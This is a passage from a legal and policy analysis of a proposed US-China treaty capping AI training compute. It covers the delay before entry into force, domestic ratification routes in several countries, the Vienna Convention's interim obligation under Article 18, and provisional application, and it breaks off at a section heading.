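Real progress is less smooth than this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to the same 2024 work. One discovery of that size during the wait would use up two years' worth of the buffer.

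Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that even a low compute cap does not pause AI progress, because data and algorithms keep improving. The draft tries to address this by also restricting research into more efficient training. But those restrictions, like the rest of the draft, would start only at entry into force, so they would not slow the progress that makes the cap less effective during the wait.

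Meanwhile the cap would become harder to accept. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. At that rate the largest runs would grow 13- to 19-fold over a 22-month wait. A fixed cap would then permit more capable models than its drafters intended, and companies at the frontier would have to give up much more to comply with it. The cap would still be useful, because it would hold developers far below what they could otherwise build.

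### Which clauses go stale

Numbers, lists and definitions that describe the technology on a particular day become outdated. Examples in the draft include its compute thresholds, its list of approved training techniques and its limit on unmonitored chips. That limit is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and will presumably get cheaper. The 1972 SALT I freeze had a similar weakness, since it limited the number of missile launchers but did not stop the missiles from improving.

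Procedures go out of date more slowly. A rule that developers must report a large training run before starting it works equally well in 2027 and 2031, as long as someone updates the definition of "large". The draft also gives countries 120 days from entry into force to register their chip clusters, and requires them to update the register at least every 90 days. The registration deadline therefore can't pass during the wait, and the updates keep the register fairly current.

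The draft's powers of revision are unusually strong. It would create a technical body to run the agreement and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, to oversee it. They could change the limits in several ways:

- The technical body may change the training thresholds, and either Council member may veto the change.
- In urgent cases, the body's Director-General may change compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.
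- The body may test models trained within the limits, to find out whether the limits need to move.
- The Council may amend the agreement itself by consensus, and it must hold a review conference every three years.

An amendment needs only the Council's agreement to take effect, so changing the text would not start a second ratification delay. This is faster, but the other parties can only recommend amendments, not vote on them.

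These powers address much of the concern about limits becoming outdated. If the cap was three times too loose on the day the agreement entered into force, the Director-General could cut it the same day, and the cut would last if the United States and China both approved. But the technical body gets its powers from the agreement, so it can't revise anything during the wait. The draft also has no article on its own entry into force, so by default every negotiating state would have to consent first.

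Negotiators could also write a cap that falls automatically, for instance by a factor of three each year after signature. If progress kept to its average rate, the cap would be at the right level when the treaty entered into force. A breakthrough like the transformer would still make it too loose, and a slowdown would make it stricter than the parties intended.

### Building up before the limits apply

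Good drafting can keep a treaty's limit up to date, but it can't by itself undo what developers finish before the limit applies. This is the stronger reason for some restraint during the wait.

Finke observes that developers who expect a cap to expire may spend its last months preparing for a burst of training. Developers who expect a cap to begin have a similar reason to train early, and they would often have time to build data centres for it. Finke cites Epoch AI's figures that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. A company could start building on the day of signature and be training models well before a treaty with the median lag entered into force.

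By Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run on a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours. In 100 days, the cluster could perform more than 800 times as many.

Under the draft, the owner of a model created before entry into force could keep using it, but any further training would count as "post-training" and be capped at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The reason for allowing continued use is practical, since by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. The rule is sensible for old models, but it is equally generous to a huge model finished just before entry into force.

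The Council may also limit yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling, but only once the agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues want governments to begin earlier by tracking domestic clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and they suggest that states voluntarily disclose large facilities.

The strength of the incentive to build up is uncertain, because no one has seen how companies respond to an approaching AI cap. Some might cancel data centres that they expected to stand half idle. A treaty can also reverse a build-up. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships, which it listed by name. AI models would be harder to eliminate than battleships, because someone can copy a model onto a few drives before the inspectors arrive.

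### Setting a baseline date

One remedy is to set a baseline date, at or before signature, that determines what states may keep. Suppose governments sign a treaty on 1 June with a baseline of 1 March. Once the treaty is in force, no one may keep or run a model trained after 1 March with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a developer trained such a model in July, before the treaty took effect, the training would remain lawful, but the developer would have to delete the model once the treaty took effect. Setting the date before signature also removes the reason to rush to train models during the last weeks of negotiation.

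The parties could record each country's stock of chips on the baseline date and require owners to switch off or hand over any chips above that number. This should be easier to enforce than a rule on models, because data centres are large and take months to build. For a model on a company's own servers, inspectors would need trustworthy records of when the company trained it and how much compute it used. If the company publishes the model during the wait, no later rule can recall the copies.

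A baseline also tends to preserve the ranking of countries on the day it is set. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China could reasonably object to a date that let American companies keep their best models and made Chinese companies delete any that caught up. A limit on running old models as well as new ones would be fairer, but it would require the leading country to give up the use of models it already had.

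A baseline date restrains developers during the wait only if they expect the treaty to enter into force soon. A company that breaks the baseline risks losing a valuable model if the lag is ten months, but if the lag is four years, it could use the model for years and replace it several times before having to delete it.

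## Choosing a faster domestic approval route

A baseline date works best when the wait before a treaty enters into force is short. Governments can often choose how to approve a treaty at home, and choosing a faster route can sometimes shorten the wait. The choice is widest in the United States, where the Constitution describes one procedure but presidents mostly use others.

### Four American routes

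In American law, "treaty" usually means an agreement that goes through the Senate. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, cites an estimate that more than 90% of the country's binding international agreements are executive agreements instead.

An **Article II treaty**, named for the article of the Constitution that describes it, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. If senators change the text, the other countries have to agree, which could reopen the negotiation.

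Both houses of Congress approve a **congressional-executive agreement** through ordinary legislation. They can vote after the president has signed, as they did for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA, or they can authorise an agreement in advance. Formally, a simple majority in each house is enough, but the Senate's rules have long required 60 votes to end debate on most bills. In a full Senate, this route therefore needs about seven fewer votes than the two-thirds required for a treaty, but it also needs approval from the House.

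A **sole executive agreement** rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote in Congress. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling financial claims with foreign governments. They are legally secure where the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority, for example to recognise a government. Where that authority is unclear, courts may consider what Congress wanted, and Mulligan considers it uncertain whether they would give effect to an agreement that Congress opposed.

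Some scholars think a president needs no specific authorisation to join an international agreement if existing law already allows the government to carry it out and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration used similar arguments to justify joining the Paris Agreement. The theory would be hard to apply to a cap on AI training, because a cap would probably require new law.

The president can also make a non-binding **political commitment**. Presidents claim they can do this without Congress, which has disputed the extent of that power since at least the 1960s. Under rules that took effect in September 2023, the State Department must report important non-binding agreements to congressional leaders every month and publish most of them within 120 days. Agreements made under defence or intelligence powers are exempt.

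Governments can make political commitments extremely quickly. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such an understanding needs no approval, but inspectors could hardly check a training run against it.

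The State Department lists eight factors for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement. For an AI cap, a need for speed and a short duration favour an executive agreement, but risks to the whole nation and past practice in arms control favour a treaty. The preference of Congress is also a factor, and it may matter most, because judges have been reluctant to rule on the choice. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question, which judges could not decide.

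### Would a training cap count as arms control?

A 1961 statute limits what a president can do alone in arms control. Under section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, no action taken under an act of Congress may oblige the country to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner" unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress passes further legislation. Until 1994 the statute had no test of military significance, so it covered even minor limits.

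The statute allows approval by legislation as well as by treaty. But when the Senate consented to the CFE Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as Article II treaties. That declaration would not stop a later Congress from passing a law, but it suggests that some senators may vote against a joint resolution because of its form.

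The prohibition in section 2573 probably does not cover a cap on private AI training, though this is debatable. It protects the armed forces and armaments "of the United States", and a commercial model in a company's data centre is neither. Congress used broader language in a neighbouring section about information for arms control officials, which covers programmes involving "technology with potential military application", but section 2573 has no such phrase.

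The opposing argument is that the armed forces buy AI from the same companies, so if those companies can't train the next model, the military can't have it either. That reasoning is too broad, because it would also make a limit on steel production count as a limit on tanks. The argument is more persuasive for a model that can itself carry out a cyberattack, since such a model is closer to a finished weapon than to a raw material like steel.

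The answer probably changes if the cap also covers the government's own training runs. An effective cap would have to cover them, because otherwise either country could move a forbidden run into a military data centre. But limiting models that the Pentagon trains for targeting or cyberattack looks much more like limiting armaments, so a cap that covers government runs is more likely to need a vote in Congress.

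A president who wanted to avoid that vote could argue from the statute's wording that it does not apply. The statute restricts action under an "Act", which arguably excludes action based only on the president's constitutional powers. It also restricts only what would "obligate" the country, and a political commitment is not legally binding. Neither argument would give the president any power over an AI company.

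### Companies need a domestic law

No approval route removes the need for a domestic law to control companies. In the United States, some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning that courts can apply them directly, but many are not. Lower courts have said or suggested that a treaty cannot create criminal penalties or spend public money by itself. Even if the Senate consented unanimously to a cap, prosecutors would need a statute to charge a company with breaking it, and inspectors would need funding from Congress. The country would still be bound internationally, and Mulligan notes that it could be in default if Congress never passed the law.

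Existing statutes might help a little. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring developers to report training runs is also a much smaller step than forbidding them.

China would also need rules for its companies. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that even a far more modest arrangement, the planned US-China channel for warning each other of AI incidents, would first require both governments to have systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

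The House has to vote on the rules for companies anyway, because they require a statute. This weakens the objection that the congressional-executive route involves the House in a matter the Senate could settle alone. Congress could approve the agreement and set the penalties in the same bill, whereas a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate as well as a bill passed by both houses.

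### Approval times in Washington

The best test of the joint-resolution route came in 1972, when the United States sent two linked agreements with the Soviet Union to Congress by different routes. President Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers, on the same day in May. The Department of State (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate as a treaty. It recommended a joint resolution of both houses for the Interim Agreement because it was "limited in scope and time" and meant to hold only until the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty.

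The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on 3 August by 88 votes to 2. The House approved the Interim Agreement two weeks later by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. The agreement then stalled in the Senate, where Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that it allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers. The administration replied that the United States was ahead in technology. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson answered, in a report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

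Jackson wanted Congress to ask that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower force levels than the Soviet Union. In a briefing transcript at the Ford Library, Senator Hugh Scott, the Republican leader, described "a blockage" over his amendment. The Senate adopted it on 14 September by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview), and the House accepted the Senate's changes on 25 September by 308 votes to 4. Nixon approved the measure on 30 September. The two governments exchanged acceptances on 3 October, and the freeze entered into force that day, according to FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972).

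The supposedly faster route took longer: Congress passed the joint resolution 122 days after signature, while the Senate approved the treaty in 69. One pair of votes can't show that this is typical, and Jackson might have held up a treaty for just as long. The delay also did little harm, because both governments understood that they would respect the limits in the meantime unless one of them announced that it was not going ahead.

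New START took longer. Obama signed it on 8 April 2010, and the Senate consented on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. In the months between, the administration promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. It is hard to say whether a joint resolution would have been quicker, because the treaty had enough support to pass either way and its opponents could have bargained over a joint resolution too.

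For the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Obama administration avoided both votes by making a political commitment. Congress responded in May 2015, before the deal was finished, by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. The act required the president to send Congress any deal, binding or not, and to hold back relief from statutory sanctions during a review. The review lasted 60 days for a deal reached that summer.

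A treaty fails if just over a third of senators oppose it. Under the Act, it was the deal's opponents who could need a two-thirds majority. Congress could block the deal by passing a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two fewer than needed, so it never reached Obama. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, and the review ended 65 days after the negotiators had finished.

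| Agreement | US route | Signature or conclusion to end of congressional action | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Article II treaty | 69 days | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Joint resolution | 122 days | Five-year term |
| New START | Article II treaty | 258 days | Extended once, to 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment with congressional review | 65 days | US left in 2018 |

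If opponents insist on the 60-vote rule for ending debate, switching from a treaty to a joint resolution saves an agreement only when roughly 60 to 66 senators support it. The ABM Treaty and New START had more support than that, and the Iran deal had far less. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would have failed either way, since it lost 48 to 51 in the Senate in 1999. An AI cap might get support in that range, but a president shouldn't count on it.

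Congress might save more time by voting before the agreement is signed. A law could authorise the president to conclude an AI agreement that met stated terms, such as a maximum cap and a right to inspect Chinese data centres. The president could then bind the country by signing. Congress would deliberate during the negotiations instead of after them, but the president would have less room to bargain.

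Authorising agreements in advance shortens the wait only if Congress does not keep a second long review. The CLOUD Act of 2018 authorised agreements on sharing electronic data with other countries. The United Kingdom and the United States signed the first one in October 2019, but it took three years to enter into force, partly because the Act gives Congress 180 days to object to each agreement.

### China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

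A faster US vote would bring the treaty into force sooner only if the other governments whose ratification it requires are also ready to ratify. Most of their procedures are easier than the American one, but few have a deadline that guarantees a quick decision.

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties divides approval between the State Council (the cabinet) and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly meetings. The Standing Committee decides on political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties agreed that it must be ratified. The Foreign Ministry sends these treaties to the State Council, which passes them to the committee. If the committee approves a treaty, China's president ratifies it. The State Council can approve less important agreements by itself.

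The Standing Committee normally meets every two months, and the law sets no deadline for its decision. China signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016, and the committee approved it in September. It took almost four years to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, from January 1993 to December 1996. The committee seldom votes down what the leadership wants, so the timing mostly depends on when the leadership decides.

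The State Council route would be quicker for an AI cap, but China could use it only if the text did not require ratification and China classed the agreement as a lesser one. That classification seems unlikely for a limit on a strategic technology.

In Russia, a 1995 law requires ratification for treaties on disarmament and arms control, and for those that need new legislation. The State Duma, the lower house, passes a ratification law by a majority of all its members. The Federation Council, the upper house, must then take up the law within 14 days, and the president has another 14 days to sign it. The Duma has no deadline, and it approved START II in April 2000, more than seven years after the treaty was signed.

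The same procedure takes days when the Russian leadership is in a hurry. President Putin asked parliament to extend New START for five years on 26 January 2021. Both chambers agreed on 27 January, Putin signed the law on 29 January, and the extension took effect on 3 February. The United States did not need a vote, because the Senate had approved the treaty in 2010 with a clause allowing one extension. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, so that governments could renew a short-term cap without starting approval again.

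The United Kingdom has the clearest timetable. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government puts a signed treaty before Parliament and may ratify it after 21 sitting days unless either house votes against ratification. That takes about five or six weeks when Parliament is sitting, and longer over a recess. Parliament does not have to hold a vote. If the House of Commons objects, the government can explain why it still wants to ratify and start another 21-day period. The Commons can object each time, so unlike the House of Lords, it can block ratification indefinitely.

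The Act also lets a minister skip the waiting period in exceptional cases, as long as neither house has already voted against the treaty. The minister must tell Parliament why. A government could plausibly use this power for an urgent AI agreement, but it would still need an ordinary act of Parliament to restrict companies, because British courts don't enforce treaties directly.

In the European Union, the Council of member governments decides whether to sign and conclude an agreement. It usually votes by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU population, but some subjects require unanimity. The European Parliament must also consent to many agreements, including those in areas where it shares lawmaking power with the Council. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets no general deadline, but Parliament and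 the Council may agree on one for Parliament's consent in an urgent situation.

The EU can ratify quickly. Parliament consented to the Paris Agreement on 4 October 2016, and the EU deposited its ratification the next day. Delay is a bigger risk when an agreement also covers matters that belong to the member states, because each of them normally has to ratify it too. EU law leaves national security to the member states, so a cap that covered the training of military AI would probably need their ratification. The EU's trade agreement with Canada also covered member-state matters, and national ratifications were still incomplete years after it was signed in 2016.

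### Speed against durability

Supporters of the quickest available route argue that developers can finish powerful models during the wait. A president who spends a year seeking a 67th vote in the Senate may get a more durable agreement, but one that covers less important models. Supporters of a joint resolution can also argue that it is more democratic, because the House represents people in proportion to population and the treaty rule lets 34 senators block an agreement that most of the country wants.

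A two-thirds Senate vote also does not guarantee that the country will stay in a treaty, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties the Senate had approved. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, and, according to the Congressional Research Service, Trump withdrew it from the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

One argument for a treaty is that China would want to know whether the next American president would keep the bargain, since it would be asking its companies to leave expensive chips idle. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that a future president could cancel a nuclear deal that Congress had not approved. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, less than three years after it was reached.

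The UN Security Council had by then endorsed the Iran deal in Resolution 2231. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018), the resolution made at least some of the deal's terms binding under international law, but US law allowed the president to bring back the sanctions even if doing so broke international law.

The Paris Agreement has been even less stable. Obama joined it without a vote in Congress, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump announced another withdrawal on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement*). A company that expected an AI cap to come and go with elections would keep its data centres ready for when it was lifted.

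In most Senates, a treaty also needs support from both parties, so the people who could later abandon it include some who voted for it. This is the best argument for the slow route, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Agreements that can win two-thirds of the Senate are already popular, and they might have lasted just as long if Congress had approved them by joint resolution. Submitting the Iran deal as a treaty would not have made it more durable, because it was unpopular in Congress from the start and the Senate would not have approved it.

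Congress could make an AI agreement harder to leave without requiring two-thirds of the Senate to approve joining it. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in leaving agreements it helped to make, and even political agreements such as the Iran deal. A December 2023 law already bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A joint resolution approving an AI cap could include the same restriction, though a president might well argue that it was unconstitutional.

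How long an agreement's limits last may depend more on the domestic law that binds companies than on the agreement's legal form. Trump could undo the American side of the Iran deal on his own because it consisted largely of sanctions relief that presidents could grant and withdraw. If Congress writes a training cap into a statute, with penalties that don't depend on the agreement staying in force, the cap remains law even if a president leaves the agreement. The president could still stop enforcing it, and Beijing would have to watch for that, but legalising larger training runs again would take another act of Congress.

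## What signature alone obliges a state to do

Even the fastest legislative approval leaves some time between signature and entry into force. During that time, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. Lawyers call this duty to the other signatories the interim obligation. It requires no clause in the treaty and no vote at home, so it would come with any AI agreement that states sign subject to ratification. How much it would restrain them depends on how its vague wording is interpreted.

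### Article 18 clause by clause

The duty covers a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification, from the day it signs, and a state that has ratified a treaty that is not yet in force. It does not cover a state that negotiates a treaty and then declines to sign, as India did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). An earlier draft, in a text from AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization), was broader than the final article. It would have covered states still negotiating and forbidden acts merely "tending to frustrate" a treaty's object.

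The United States has not joined the Vienna Convention, but this probably makes little difference here. *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024) describes Article 18 as customary law that applies to every state except persistent objectors.

The article only requires states to refrain from certain acts. A government that had signed a training cap would not have to register its chips, admit inspectors or pass a law for its companies. This leaves a serious gap, because the government might not even have to stop a company from training a huge model. International law generally does not treat a private company's conduct as the state's own unless the state directs or controls it.

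A state that has only signed is bound by the duty until it has "made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified is bound until entry into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". The Convention sets no length for an undue delay. A wait near the historical median of 22 months would hardly qualify. But if the United States ratified an AI treaty promptly and China had still not done so six years later, the United States could reasonably argue that its duty had lapsed.

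The proviso about delay appears only in the clause on states that have ratified. Read literally, this gives an odd result for the CTBT, which has waited 30 years. The 179 states that have ratified it could argue that the delay has released them, while the United States and China, which have only signed, could not. (One answer is that the ratifying states mostly signed too, and that their duty as signatories continues.)

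### Rival tests for "defeating" a treaty

A treaty's object and purpose are roughly its essential goals. Courts look for them in the title, the preamble, the opening articles and sometimes the negotiating record. The word "defeat" is harder to interpret, and the Vienna Convention does not define it or use it anywhere else. Rydberg considers it a high threshold, and a signatory can avoid crossing it without complying with the treaty's individual provisions.

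Under the traditional approach, a state violates the duty if the effect of its act is to make later performance impossible or pointless. Hersch Lauterpacht, who worked on the Convention's early drafts for the International Law Commission, gave the example of a state that had agreed to hand over territory and the public property on it. If the state disposed of all that property before ratifying, it would violate the duty, because no property would be left to hand over. In 1935, a group at Harvard gave a less extreme example, in which a state signs a promise not to fortify a place on its frontier, then builds fortifications there while ratification is pending. The state could still demolish them later, so the group was apparently willing to find a violation even when performance remained possible.

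A stricter test is whether the act breaks one of the treaty's core provisions. Michie, a writer on arms control law whom Rydberg quotes, argued that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions before it entered into force. Rydberg herself thinks breaking a core provision may defeat a treaty but does not do so automatically, because Article 18 protects the treaty as a whole.

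Other lawyers look at intent. Klabbers (2001), in *How to Defeat a Treaty's Object and Purpose Pending Entry into Force*, describes a state that signs a disarmament convention and keeps buying the weapons the convention will ban. He finds no violation on an ordinary reading of Article 18, because the purchases don't defeat the convention and, if anything, show why it is needed. Angola, for example, faced heavy criticism for using landmines after signing the landmine convention, but the convention still entered into force in 1999.

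Klabbers finds this result unsatisfactory for treaties that set general rules rather than exchange one thing for another. He proposes asking whether a state's conduct clearly shows an intent to undermine the treaty. This should be easier to apply than a test of what officials privately intended, but judges would still have to decide which conduct shows that intent.

The last approach protects what the other side was entitled to expect. In the *Opel Austria* case, the European Community imposed a duty on Austrian gearboxes shortly before the entry into force of a trade agreement that prohibited such duties. A European court annulled the duty in 1997, relying on the legitimate expectations of the manufacturer, Opel Austria. In *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty* (2010), Jonas and Saunders give a related reason for the rule. They think Article 18 exists to preserve the status quo at signature,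 so that legislatures can review the bargain their governments actually struck.

Courts have not settled which test is right. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has ever held that a state violated Article 18 itself.

### Three acts under a training cap

Suppose a government signs a treaty capping training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. While ratification is pending, it does one of three things in its own facilities, so the act is clearly the state's. The table shows how the four tests apply.

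| Act | Makes performance impossible or pointless? | Breaks a core provision? | Shows intent to undermine? | Upsets the status quo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run above the cap | Usually not | Yes | Depends on timing and secrecy | Depends on its size |
| Building an undeclared data centre | Not while the state can still declare it | Not yet | Yes, if the state is hiding it from future inspectors | Perhaps |
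| Destroying records inspectors need | Yes, if nothing can replace them | Probably | Yes, unless the deletion was routine | Yes |

**One run above the cap** may well be lawful. After it finishes, the government can still obey the cap when the treaty enters into force, and the cap would still restrict every later run. Only the core-provision test clearly indicates a violation, and in Rydberg's view even that result would not be conclusive.

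Whether a training run before the treaty enters into force would defeat the treaty's purpose could depend on how the treaty states that purpose. If the purpose is to limit the size of training runs, one early run does little damage. If it is to prevent anyone from creating AI smarter than people, and the run creates it, the treaty can no longer achieve its purpose. But the government may not know beforehand whether a run will create such AI.

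The status quo test is also hard to apply in a field that moves this fast. A training run ten times larger than the largest at signature upsets the status quo if that means the size of the largest run at the time. But the same run might be what everyone expected if the status quo includes developers' usual practice of training larger models each year.

There is a good counterargument for a treaty between two rivals. A cap agreed by the United States and China would be close to an exchange, with each side giving up large training runs because the other does. If one signatory trained one more model and kept it, it would take something its rival could not get back. That looks more like disposing of the promised property than like Angola's use of landmines, especially if the model gave the signatory a lasting lead.

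**An undeclared data centre** would not necessarily breach a signatory's obligations, because there is no duty to declare anything before the treaty enters into force. With a registration deadline like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a government could build a large centre, register it after entry into force and comply fully. Its position would be much worse if it put the centre underground and falsified the electricity records, since the only obvious reason would be to evade inspectors later. The Harvard group's fortifications are the nearest precedent, but those were forbidden outright, and a data centre probably would not be.

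**Destroying records** is probably a violation. If the treaty sets a baseline date, inspectors may need training logs to tell which models a state may keep. Once the state deletes those logs, ratification can't restore them, just as it couldn't restore the property in Lauterpacht's example. Deliberate deletion would also satisfy the intent test and deprive the other side of evidence it expected to have.

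However, if inspectors could reconstruct the runs from chip purchases and electricity bills, the deletion would obstruct the treaty without defeating it.

Article 18 therefore protects the evidence better than it protects the cap. Negotiators could easily improve on this by stating in the preamble that the treaty's purpose includes, from the date of signature, preserving training records and preventing runs above the cap. This would not make the cap binding early, but a signatory would find it harder to argue that a large run did not defeat the treaty's purpose.

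### Ending the duty by letter

A signatory can end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify. The United States signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in December 2000. In May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, that the country did not intend to become a party and that "the United States has no legal obligations arising from its signature". The Trump administration used nearly the same words in July 2019 about the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had signed in September 2013.

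People often call this "unsigning". The letters are also decent evidence that the US government takes the interim obligation seriously, since it would not need to disclaim a duty it thought its signature had never created. Jonas and Saunders attribute the 2002 letter to worry about how far the duty might reach, including whether the United States might have to surrender suspects to the court.

Governments have also used less formal means to show that they do not intend to join a treaty. President Ronald Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that an addition to the Geneva Conventions was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and that he would not submit it. The Bush administration never sent a letter about the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and maintained that its repeated public statements were clear enough. When Russia gave up on START II in 2002, its foreign ministry announced that Russia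 was no longer under the duty. At the conference that adopted the Convention, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way to show an intention not to join was to defeat the treaty. Other delegations objected that this would make Article 18 useless, because every violation would also end the duty. Rydberg concludes that a state should give notice publicly and with some formality, preferably through the depositary.

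According to Rydberg, a formal letter ends the duty on the day the depositary receives it, even if the other states hear of it later. There is no waiting period, so a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could pass the cap the same day.

Rydberg argues that the United States violated Article 18 before its 2002 letter by seeking agreements that barred other countries from surrendering Americans to the court. The dates don't fit this well, because Washington signed the first such agreement, with Romania, in August 2002, three months after the letter. The episode better illustrates how a government can end the duty first and then work against the treaty freely.

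### May CTBT signatories test nuclear weapons?

The longest-running dispute over Article 18 concerns the CTBT, whose ban on all nuclear explosions is much simpler than a training cap. Three of the treaty's holdouts, the United States, China and Russia, are nuclear powers that have signed it. Carlson (2019) reports that most people consider the ban part of the treaty's object and purpose, so that signatories may not test, but that this is "not universally accepted".

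The case against testing is that a test ban treaty has little purpose apart from stopping tests, and one explosion by a major power could lead others to follow until nobody wanted the treaty any more. But Jonas and Saunders write that one could reasonably believe the United States may conduct one test, or even ten, without defeating the treaty. After ten tests it could still ratify and stop. The same argument makes it hard to condemn a single training run above a cap.

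It is also unclear whether the United States still has the duty. After the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to several signatories, including China and Russia. Rydberg reads the letter as declaring that the country would not join, but doubts that the duty ended, because Albright also promised that the country would keep acting in accordance with its obligations as a signatory. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, and the Biden administration reversed that position on paper, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). If the Trump administration's statement ended the duty, Article 18 has no rule on whether a later government can revive it.

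No signatory has openly tested since the treaty opened for signature in 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed, carried out all the known tests since then, fewer than a dozen. This record is only weak evidence that signature restrains states, because the main nuclear powers had already stopped testing before they signed, and each has had reason to fear that its own test would lead others to test.

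The most recent threats point to that fear more than to the law. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would test only if Washington did so first. Article 18 contains no such condition. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, likewise warned of "reciprocal tests and an arms race".

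### Restraint without inspectors

Article 18 creates no body to investigate a suspected violation. Another signatory could take the matter to the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia do not accept it for disputes in general. In practice the injured state would protest, retaliate or refuse to ratify, though refusing to ratify would do little to punish a government that had already lost interest in the treaty.

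Detection would be harder for AI than for nuclear tests, since seismometers can pick up an underground explosion from far away but not a training run. The destruction of records might go unnoticed until inspectors asked for them years later.

The duty could still be useful because it gives a government's lawyers a reason to object when an official proposes deleting logs, and it pushes a state that wants to abandon the treaty to announce this, which warns the others. It would be reckless to rely on the duty to stop a training run that a government badly wanted. States that want the cap itself to bind them before entry into force would have to agree to apply it provisionally, which would oblige them to carry out the terms they chose.

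## Applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. If two governments provisionally applied a training cap from the day they signed it, a government that trained a model above the cap a month later would be breaking international law. Under the Article 18 duty alone, it probably would not be.

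Provisional application is difficult because each government has to accept a duty to apply the treaty before its legislature has finished considering it. States have dealt with this by applying only some provisions, letting each state opt in, or making the duty depend on domestic law. Making the duty depend on domestic law led to a dispute over $50 billion.

### How states agree to it

Usually the treaty has a clause on provisional application. If it doesn't, the International Law Commission's 2021 Guide says states can agree through a separate treaty, a decision of an international conference or organisation, or a declaration by one state that the others accept. Caribbean governments used a separate treaty in 2002 to start a climate change centre whose founding agreement still needed seven ratifications. (The Guide is not binding, and although it mostly describes existing law, parts of it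 are recommendations.)

The agreement also settles which states are covered and when the duty starts. It can cover every signatory or only those that opt in. The duty can start at signature, on a fixed date, or when a state notifies the depositary. The Commission thinks provisionally applying only part of a treaty is particularly helpful for clauses on monitoring bodies, which can then start work early.

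### What provisional application requires

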